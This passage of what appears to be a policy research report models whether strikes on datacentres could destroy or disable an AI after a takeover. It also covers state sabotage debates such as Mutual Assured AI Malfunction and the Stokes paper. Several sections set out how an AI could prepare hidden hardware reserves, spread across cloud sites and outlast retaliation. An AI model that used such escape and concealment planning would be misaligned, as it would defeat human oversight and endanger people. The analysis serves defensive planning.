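A cavern 100 metres across could therefore get rid of the heat from only about three nodes this way in the long run, though it could absorb more in the first years. A larger installation has to carry its heat outside in water or air. If the water warms by 10 degrees, removing each megawatt takes about 24 litres a second, so a gigawatt takes 24 cubic metres a second, the flow of a small river. Sites near cold water have an advantage, but the heat still comes out where an infrared camera might detect it.

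The other limits are power and time. A large underground site needs the same power lines or fuel supply as one on the surface, and digging takes longer than building a steel hall. Builders also have to remove the rock. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that intelligence agencies already have geophysical methods for detecting underground construction.

The extra cost of building underground might not deter an owner who expected a nuclear strike. *Methodology* puts a gigawatt of IT power at about $38 billion, of which $12 billion is for construction, land and equipment other than computers and networks. If building underground doubled that $12 billion, the total would rise by about a third. Companies avoid building underground because customers don't pay them to survive a nuclear strike.

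A rock cavern might protect chips from a nuclear explosion, but they couldn't run if the explosion destroyed the power lines and cooling outside. The AI would lose that hardware only until someone repaired the damage, as it would in a blackout.

### Hardware in orbit

The AI hardware documented in orbit up to early 2026 was less than one node, although companies have announced enormous orbital datacentres. A Chinese group launched twelve computing satellites in May 2025 and gave their combined speed as 5 quadrillion operations a second, which is at most 2.5 H100e. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100. Even if later launches in 2026 had multiplied this total by a thousand, satellites would hold less than 0.01 percent of the world's AI hardware.

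In January 2026 SpaceX asked the American communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing, though the application doesn't oblige it to build them. Google plans to launch two test satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027. Nobody has run even a 10-megawatt datacentre in space.

A gigawatt of hardware in orbit would need about 2.5 square kilometres of solar panels, if they turned 30 percent of the sunlight into electricity. It would also need more than a square kilometre of radiators, since a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. At 100 kilowatts per satellite, the hardware would fill 10,000 satellites.

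Such a fleet would be easy to find, because radar can track objects of this size and their orbits are predictable. Hitting it would be much harder, because each satellite would be a separate aim point and only the United States, Russia, China and India have destroyed a satellite in a test. A high-altitude nuclear explosion might disable many at once, as the American test of 1962 did to several, but the attacker could not choose which ones or be sure of disabling them all. The AI could not replace failed satellites without rockets, factories and launch sites on the ground. If SpaceX's plan or something like it succeeds, the counts in this report will need another category of target.

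### What an AI could prepare in advance

Before attacking, an AI that expected retaliation would have reason to place working copies of itself where a strike was unlikely to reach them. It might not need secret buildings, since closed models already run in many commercial datacentres. But copies that have to keep running after the attack need chips, electricity and upkeep, and obtaining these leaves traces.

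Large purchases attract attention, but attention alone may not prevent smuggling. In one of the smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists, a $120 million order for about 2,400 chips was so big that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation. Epoch AI still counts those chips as allegedly smuggled.

People are another risk to secrecy. MIRI argues that secretly training a frontier model on scattered machines would take tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians visiting each one, and that nobody could guarantee that all the technicians would keep quiet. The argument is convincing for a project of that size, but it is much weaker for ten nodes, which can run ten copies of V4 Pro but can't train a successor from scratch.

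Adding hidden sites would make the reserve more likely to survive, but it would also make the plan more likely to be exposed. Suppose each site independently has a 5 percent chance of being discovered before the attack. The chance that at least one is discovered is 40 percent with 10 sites and 99.4 percent with 100. Suppose instead that 10 sites all remain secret until the attack, and that the surviving states then have a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one. There is still a 65 percent chance that at least one escapes. The 5 and 90 percent figures are invented. Investigators who found an unexplained cluster might mistake it for smuggling and look no further. They might also trace it to the other sites, so the discoveries wouldn't be independent.

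A very small reserve also wears out. V4 Pro takes up 893 gigabytes. An eight-chip H200 node that had lost one chip would still have enough memory, at 987 gigabytes, but one that had lost two would have only 846. If 8 percent of chips failed each year, as in the middle row of the earlier table, the chance that a node had lost at least two chips would be 13 percent after one year and 82 percent after five. Spare chips would help, but a person or machine would have to install them.

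Microsoft's Project Natick is a reason to expect slower wear. For two years from 2018, the company left 864 servers without maintenance in a sealed, nitrogen-filled container on the seabed off Scotland. They failed about one eighth as often as comparable servers on land. The servers lacked modern accelerators and drew power through a cable from shore. Still, the trial makes it plausible that a small reserve with a reliable power supply could run for several years without a technician.

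### Can a reserve be small enough to hide and large enough to matter?

One view, close to Karnofsky's in Cold Takes, is that hidden hardware defeats retaliation. This is right if the goal is to eliminate the model, because a single overlooked node would be enough for it to survive, and no realistic search could rule one out.

The opposite view is that any reserve small enough to hide is too small to matter. An AI on a few dozen nodes couldn't run armies or industries around the world, or do enough experiments to improve itself quickly. How much it could do with its existing capabilities has to be estimated separately, but it would have to win back a damaged world from armed survivors who knew it existed.

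Both judgments are reasonable at the extremes, and the disagreement is mostly about reserves of perhaps 10,000 to 600,000 H100e. The 585,000 H100e that might go untraced under Plan A could be six sites of about 100,000 each. Any of these could train a successor, but satellites would have a good chance of finding them. The hardware could also be spread across 73,000 single nodes, which satellite images would never find, although nobody has shown that scattered machines can train a frontier model. The worst case for the retaliating states is probably several dozen sites of about 10,000 H100e, each large enough to train a model and too ordinary to stand out.

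An audit that followed chips from the factory to working servers would help most. It would have to report the size of the installations where the missing chips might be, because the same total could be spread across six large sites or 73,000 small ones. Nvidia did an audit of this kind for one company when it compared Megaspeed's imports with its servers. Better evidence about how often hidden clusters are discovered would also help, since Epoch AI's range of 10 to 80 percent is wide enough to support either side. A trial like Natick with modern accelerators, run for five years without outside power, spare parts or technicians, would show whether a small reserve could last long enough to be dangerous.

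## Estimates for three cases and what partial destruction achieves

How much of an AI a strike would destroy depends on how far the AI has spread beforehand. The estimates cover an AI that runs only at its developer's large sites, one with copies in cloud datacentres around the world, and one that also has a hidden reserve. They all assume that a single warhead destroys a correctly located target 80 percent of the time, that failures are independent, and that each site needs one aim point for nuclear weapons, though it would need more for conventional ones.

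### An AI at its developer's large sites

An unreleased model that its developer uses internally might run in only a few places. SpaceXAI had nearly 90 percent of its hardware on two campuses at the end of 2025, while Google had perhaps 47 AI sites. A developer between these extremes, with 3 million H100e, would have 18 sites if each held about 167,000, the average on Epoch AI's list.

| Warheads per site | Chance of destroying both of 2 sites | All of 18 sites | All of 50 sites |
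|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 92% | 48% | 13% |
| Three | 98% | 87% | 67% |
| Four | 99.7% | 97% | 92% |

Targeting each of the 18 sites with four warheads would take 72, and France alone has 80 to 100 at sea, so by warhead count alone, one submarine could probably eliminate this AI. But the warheads on one missile have to land in the same general region, so the submarine might run out of missiles before it had covered 18 scattered sites. Incapacitating the AI is much easier, since two warheads per site would give the attackers a better than 99 percent chance of leaving it with less than a fifth of its hardware.

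The estimate depends most on whether the AI is really confined to the listed sites. If a copy is running at an unlisted nineteenth site, the chance of eliminating the AI drops from 97 percent to zero, however many warheads the attackers have. The leading closed models available to customers would not count as confined today, because several cloud companies already serve them.

### An AI in cloud datacentres worldwide

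An AI that took over the cloud companies' systems could use most of the world's 39 million H100 equivalents, spread across 500 to 1,900 sites. The submarines of the five main nuclear powers could cover 420 to 640 aim points with two warheads each, and two warheads have a 96 percent chance of destroying a target.

In the middle estimate there are 1,000 sites. The surviving commanders know where all of them are, share them out without overlap, and fire at the largest 530. The 99 listed sites hold 16.5 million H100e. The next 431 hold about 25,000 each, or 10.8 million together:

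(16.5 + 10.8) × 0.96 = 26.2 million H100e destroyed.

The AI keeps 12.8 million, a third of what it had. Changing one input at a time shows which of them the answer depends on:

| Input | Range tried | Hardware the AI keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 500 to 1,900 | 4% to 46% |
| The attackers' list | Complete to public only | 33% to 59% |
| Aim points covered | 640 to 420 | 26% to 40% |
| World total | 30 to 50 million H100e | 27% to 38% |
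| Chance that one warhead works | 90% to 70% | 31% to 36% |

The number of sites affects the result most, but it is one of the least certain inputs because it depends on guesses about the size of datacentres that Epoch AI hasn't listed. This attack reduces the AI to a fifth of its hardware if the world has no more than about 700 AI sites, but not if it has more. The reliability of the weapons matters far less, as long as their failures are independent.

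Retaliation could not eliminate the model or prevent recovery. Even if there were only 500 sites and the attackers fired at every one, about 20 would survive, and nearly any of those could be used to train a new large model.

### An AI with a hidden reserve as well

A hidden reserve makes little difference to an AI that is already in clouds around the world. The plausible reserves in the previous section held 10,000 to 600,000 H100e, perhaps at 1 to 60 ordinary-looking sites. The largest is 1.5 percent of the world's hardware. In the middle estimate, the AI already keeps 12.8 million H100e, so even the largest reserve adds less than 5 percent.

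The reserve matters far more to an AI that otherwise runs only at its developer's sites. A strike would probably destroy all 18 of those sites, leaving the AI with only the reserve. If the AI had 10 hidden sites and the attackers had a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, the chance of elimination would fall from 97 percent to 34 percent. A reserve of 600,000 H100e would also be 17 percent of that AI's total hardware, so the AI would be close to the one-fifth threshold even if no visible site survived.

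| | Developer's large sites | Clouds worldwide | Clouds and a hidden reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware before the strike | 1–5 million H100e | 30–50 million H100e | The same, plus 10,000–600,000 |
| Sites | 2–50 | 500–1,900 | The same, plus 1–60 unknown |
| Nuclear aim points | 2–50 | 500–1,900, fewer if neighbours share one | The same, plus an unknown number |
| Hardware left | Probably none; 0.3–8% chance that a site survives | 4–50% with a complete list, about 59% with the public one | Up to 1.5 percentage points more |
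| Standard met | Elimination | None in the middle estimate, incapacitation if sites are few and known | The same, but elimination fails even if every known site is destroyed |
| Input that matters most | Whether the AI is really confined | The number of sites | Whether anyone finds the reserve |

The ranges for the developer's sites are based on four warheads per site. The columns all exclude the thousands of universities, hospitals and offices that might own one suitable server. Including them would barely change the hardware figures but would make elimination even less likely.

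### What a small remainder could do

A fifth of the world's hardware is 7.8 million H100e, more than the five leading developers together had in December 2025. An AI with that much left might not be incapacitated. The threshold came from an invented example, so it needs checking against what the surviving hardware could do.

One percent of the 20 million H100e that chipmakers had delivered by the end of 2025 is 200,000, or 25,000 nodes. At about 700 streams per node, the rate of DeepSeek's service in early 2025, those nodes could run 17.5 million streams. They could run about half a million streams of a model that used 35 times as many parameters per token. One percent of the late-2026 total could run nearly twice as many streams of either model.

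This is a crude calculation, and different assumptions from the same public record give very different answers:

| Assumption | Streams per node | Streams on 25,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 2025 service, output nodes only | 700 | 17.5 million |
| The same, including nodes that process prompts | 410 | 10 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on linked H20 nodes | 128–256 | 3.2–6.4 million |
| The same, with a million tokens of context per stream | 32 | 800,000 |
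| A model with 35 times the parameters per token of DeepSeek's 2025 model | 20 | 500,000 |

The V4 Pro rows are probably too low for this purpose, because an H20 node has much less computing power than eight H100s. The last row assumes that output falls in exact proportion to the parameters used per token, which ignores memory and the links between servers. All the rows assume that the nodes work properly and are in groups large enough to run a big model together. Scattered surviving nodes with broken cooling would produce less. But better software could raise the totals within weeks, as it did for V4 Pro after its release.

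It is also unclear how many streams equal one person. If a programmer's job takes ten streams that check one another's work, the half a million streams running on one percent of the hardware would replace 50,000 programmers. That is still as many as a large software company employs, and the streams run day and night.

A stream only produces text, though. It can write software, break into a computer, plan a campaign or give orders to people willing to follow them, but it can't replace a burnt-out power transformer. Physical work is limited by the supply of robots, vehicles, machine tools and obedient people. If an AI had 100,000 robots and used ten streams to direct each one, it would need a million streams. Another 16 million would help it design better robots, but wouldn't speed up repairs until those robots were built.

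Weapons have a similar limit. At 20 tokens a second, even 100 tokens of reasoning take five seconds, which is too slow to fly a drone. Drones would have to carry smaller programs on their own chips. A strike that destroyed every datacentre would stop new plans, but drones already in the field could keep following their last orders.

How much hardware is too little therefore depends on the activity. Directing a damaged industry may take less than one percent of the world's AI hardware, because the industry would run short of machines and materials long before the AI ran short of streams. Repeating the original attack might take even less, if the AI still had the means to carry it out. Research on better AI suffers most from a loss of hardware, because experiments use computing power directly. With 200,000 H100e, an AI would have about a ninth of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of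 2025 for research and customers combined. An attack that left one percent of the world's AI hardware would slow self-improvement badly but might have little effect on a war already under way.

### Threatening sabotage before a takeover

States could also attack AI hardware much earlier, to stop a rival from building a dangerous AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will do this, and that the prospect of such attacks should restrain everyone. The AI that states fear is artificial superintelligence, which Delaney defines in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* as a system that exceeds human capabilities in all strategically important domains.

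The argument is that such a system would give its owner a military advantage, so rivals would see a bid for it as a threat to their survival. AI projects are large and exposed, which makes them comparatively easy to sabotage, whether by quietly spoiling a training run or by firing missiles at a datacentre. A government that expects sabotage has little to gain from racing ahead alone. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear powers, and think the leading AI states are already in this situation.

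Most critics attack the political side of the argument. They say that training progresses gradually, so no particular event shows a rival when to strike. The attacker also risks massive retaliation, and a state that believed superintelligence was close might accept heavy damage to get there first.

Modern War Institute's *Data center warfare* notes that American and Chinese datacentres are mostly inside their own countries' borders, which protects them from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. Even a building with no defence against missiles may be fairly safe, because hitting it would start a war with a nuclear power. That protection would be weaker after a takeover, because the government that used to threaten retaliation might no longer exist.

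The idea reached a wider public in August 2026 through *Superpowers and AGI*, a paper by the former White House official Jacob Stokes for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper examines what would happen between the United States and China if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks, were imminent or already existed.

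Press coverage presented Stokes's argument as a call to bomb Chinese datacentres. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reports that Stokes wants the United States to prepare for steps up to and including such strikes. Stokes's own summary makes the milder recommendation that American officials rehearse, in a scenario exercise, when and how they might act against a Chinese AGI project. He discusses military strikes as one of the options open to the country that is behind. That country could also sabotage the leader's systems through infiltrators or cyberattacks, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Missiles and bombs are "the final option", which he says would "carry the most escalation risk", as quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*.

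TechRadar reports Stokes as saying that the United States "should" try sabotage, while Wilkins quotes the same passage as saying that the lagging state "could" do so. Both also suggest that Stokes treats AGI as inevitable, but CNAS assumes it only for the sake of the analysis and makes no judgment about whether it will arrive.

Stokes also gives a reason not to strike. He argues that building AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, because the country that built it would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. If he is right, a rival has more time to respond than Hendrycks and colleagues suppose, and less reason to risk nuclear war over a training run.

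China's state-run press reacted angrily. Global Times' *Military strikes on China’s data centers?* equates talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure with terrorism and stresses that both countries have nuclear weapons. It also notes that Stokes acknowledged the danger of escalation.

Even without that danger, the attackers would have trouble finding the targets. If China has about a tenth of the world's AI hardware, it has roughly 4 million H100e, and Huawei's Horinger site accounts for only 2 percent of that. Public debate about bombing datacentres also gives China a reason to disperse and conceal the rest, which would make it harder to retaliate later against an AI running there.

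States attack datacentres for more ordinary reasons. Iranian state media claimed the Revolutionary Guards had targeted Amazon's facility in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*.

### How long strikes would delay a rival

A 2026 post on LessWrong tries to work out how much time sabotage would buy, using a model of attacks on American and Chinese AI hardware. It has four main inputs:

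- The amount of "effective compute" needed to build a given level of AI, such as superintelligence. Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so a method that halves the operations needed for a result doubles it.
- A forecast of the world's computing capacity, which the author divides between countries using Epoch AI's data. China starts with about 14 percent and has 9 percent by the time of the strike, because the author expects tighter controls on imports, smuggling and remote access.
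- A model of software progress, in which more hardware allows more experiments and so leads to better algorithms.
- The strike itself, which lowers the forecast of capacity. The delay is the extra time the country then needs to reach the target.

The author compares three levels of attack:

| Level | What the attacker destroys | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either 50–90% of a country's existing AI hardware, or the chip supply chain | Little delay from destroying hardware; at best nearly ten times as much from destroying the supply chain, if the attack comes early |
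| Medium | Both | Not much more delay at its peak, but later attacks still work |
| Maximal | Both, and then 90% of new hardware every month | The longest delay |

Destroying hardware alone does little because each year's new chips outnumber all the existing ones. Attacking the supply chain prevents new chips from being made, but it works best early, when hardly anyone has seen evidence of the danger. By the time frightening models exist, most of the chips needed for the next step are already installed.

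For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, none of the three levels produces a delay of more than three years. The author's rule of thumb for strikes in general is one to five years. Much of this limit comes from software, because missiles can't undo an algorithm that researchers have already discovered, and the surviving hardware can keep running experiments.

The attacked country can recover much of the lost time by pooling its remaining hardware. In the model, the government gives the leading project nine-tenths of all surviving and future hardware, and the project stops serving customers and uses all its hardware for AI research. This nearly cancels the effect of a medium attack. After some of the lighter attacks, the leading project ends up with more hardware than it would have had in peacetime, so an attacker could speed up the project it meant to stop.

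The author expects an effective attack to involve several dozen targets, counting both datacentres and the supply chain, and notes that each target may take several strikes. That number is probably too low for the heavier attacks, because the author extrapolates from Epoch AI's lists of known clusters and large sites, which favour big installations. By the earlier estimate, destroying 80 percent of the world's hardware would mean hitting at least 350 sites. The delays don't depend on the number of targets, because the model calculates them from the percentage destroyed.

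China would have the harder task because it would need to hit more sites than the United States would, farther from home, with forces less suited to the job. It would also lose much of its own chip supply, since it depends on Nvidia chips that it imports or smuggles in.

The time gained may also be less useful, because a country that has just been bombed is likely to hurry and to move its projects into hardened buildings under military control, and these are bad conditions for careful safety work. The author concludes that strikes on hardware can't hold back a determined rival indefinitely, and that governments should find out whether threats of milder action, such as cyberattacks, would deter one.

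### When nobody is left to rebuild

In the LessWrong model, the attacked country keeps building datacentres as fast as planned. The author admits that investors might hesitate, but a government could pay instead. A takeover that killed most people would leave few construction crews, chip engineers or investors, so the model's most important assumption, that construction continues, may not hold.

Suppose a strike destroys 90 percent of the world's 39 million H100e and leaves 3.9 million. On the trend before the attack, builders would add about 62 million in the following year. If they somehow kept to that schedule, total capacity would pass its level before the strike after eight months and reach 66 million after twelve. The strike would set growth back about five months. If building stopped instead and 8 percent of the chips failed each year, the loss would be close to permanent, and the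 AI would have 2.6 million H100e after five years.

Other parts of the model apply better, and they favour the AI. It could pool hardware without a government decree, because an AI that had killed most of its users would have few customers to serve. It could also take over hardware that used to run advertising systems and other companies' models. In the middle estimate for an AI in clouds worldwide, it keeps 12.8 million H100e after the retaliation. If its developer had 3 million before the takeover, that is more than four times the hardware the AI started with, assuming it can keep those sites powered.

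Software would also keep improving, though more slowly with less hardware for experiments. The survivors could hardly carry out the maximal attack, because submarines need a working port to reload, and hitting new sites every month would take a steady supply of weapons and satellite images.

The three-year limit on the delay matters less in a takeover, because it measures how long a country takes to reach superintelligence, and an AI able to kill most of humanity may already be superintelligent. The delay's value to the surviving states would depend on how they used it. They could search for remaining hardware, restore communications and stop the AI from making repairs, whereas a peacetime attacker spends the same years waiting for a rival to catch up.

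If the AI can make chips without people, it could recover with a smaller industry than today's. Chipmakers delivered about 9 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, or 36 million a year. Suppose the AI has 3.9 million left after the strike and chips fail at the same rate. If it kept a tenth of the old production, it would be back above 7.8 million, a fifth of the original total, in a little over a year. If it kept one percent, its 360,000 new H100e a year would barely replace the chips that failed, and it would never have more than 4.5 million. It would need to keep a little under 2 percent to reach 7.8 million eventually.

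Whether an AI could keep 2 percent of the chip industry running depends mostly on when it attacks. If it still relies on human engineers, killing them would probably stop production even before anyone strikes the factories. If it has its own factories, as in *AI 2027*, they would need to produce only a small share of today's output. Unless the surviving states destroyed those factories too, the AI would undo much of the damage from their first strike within a few years.
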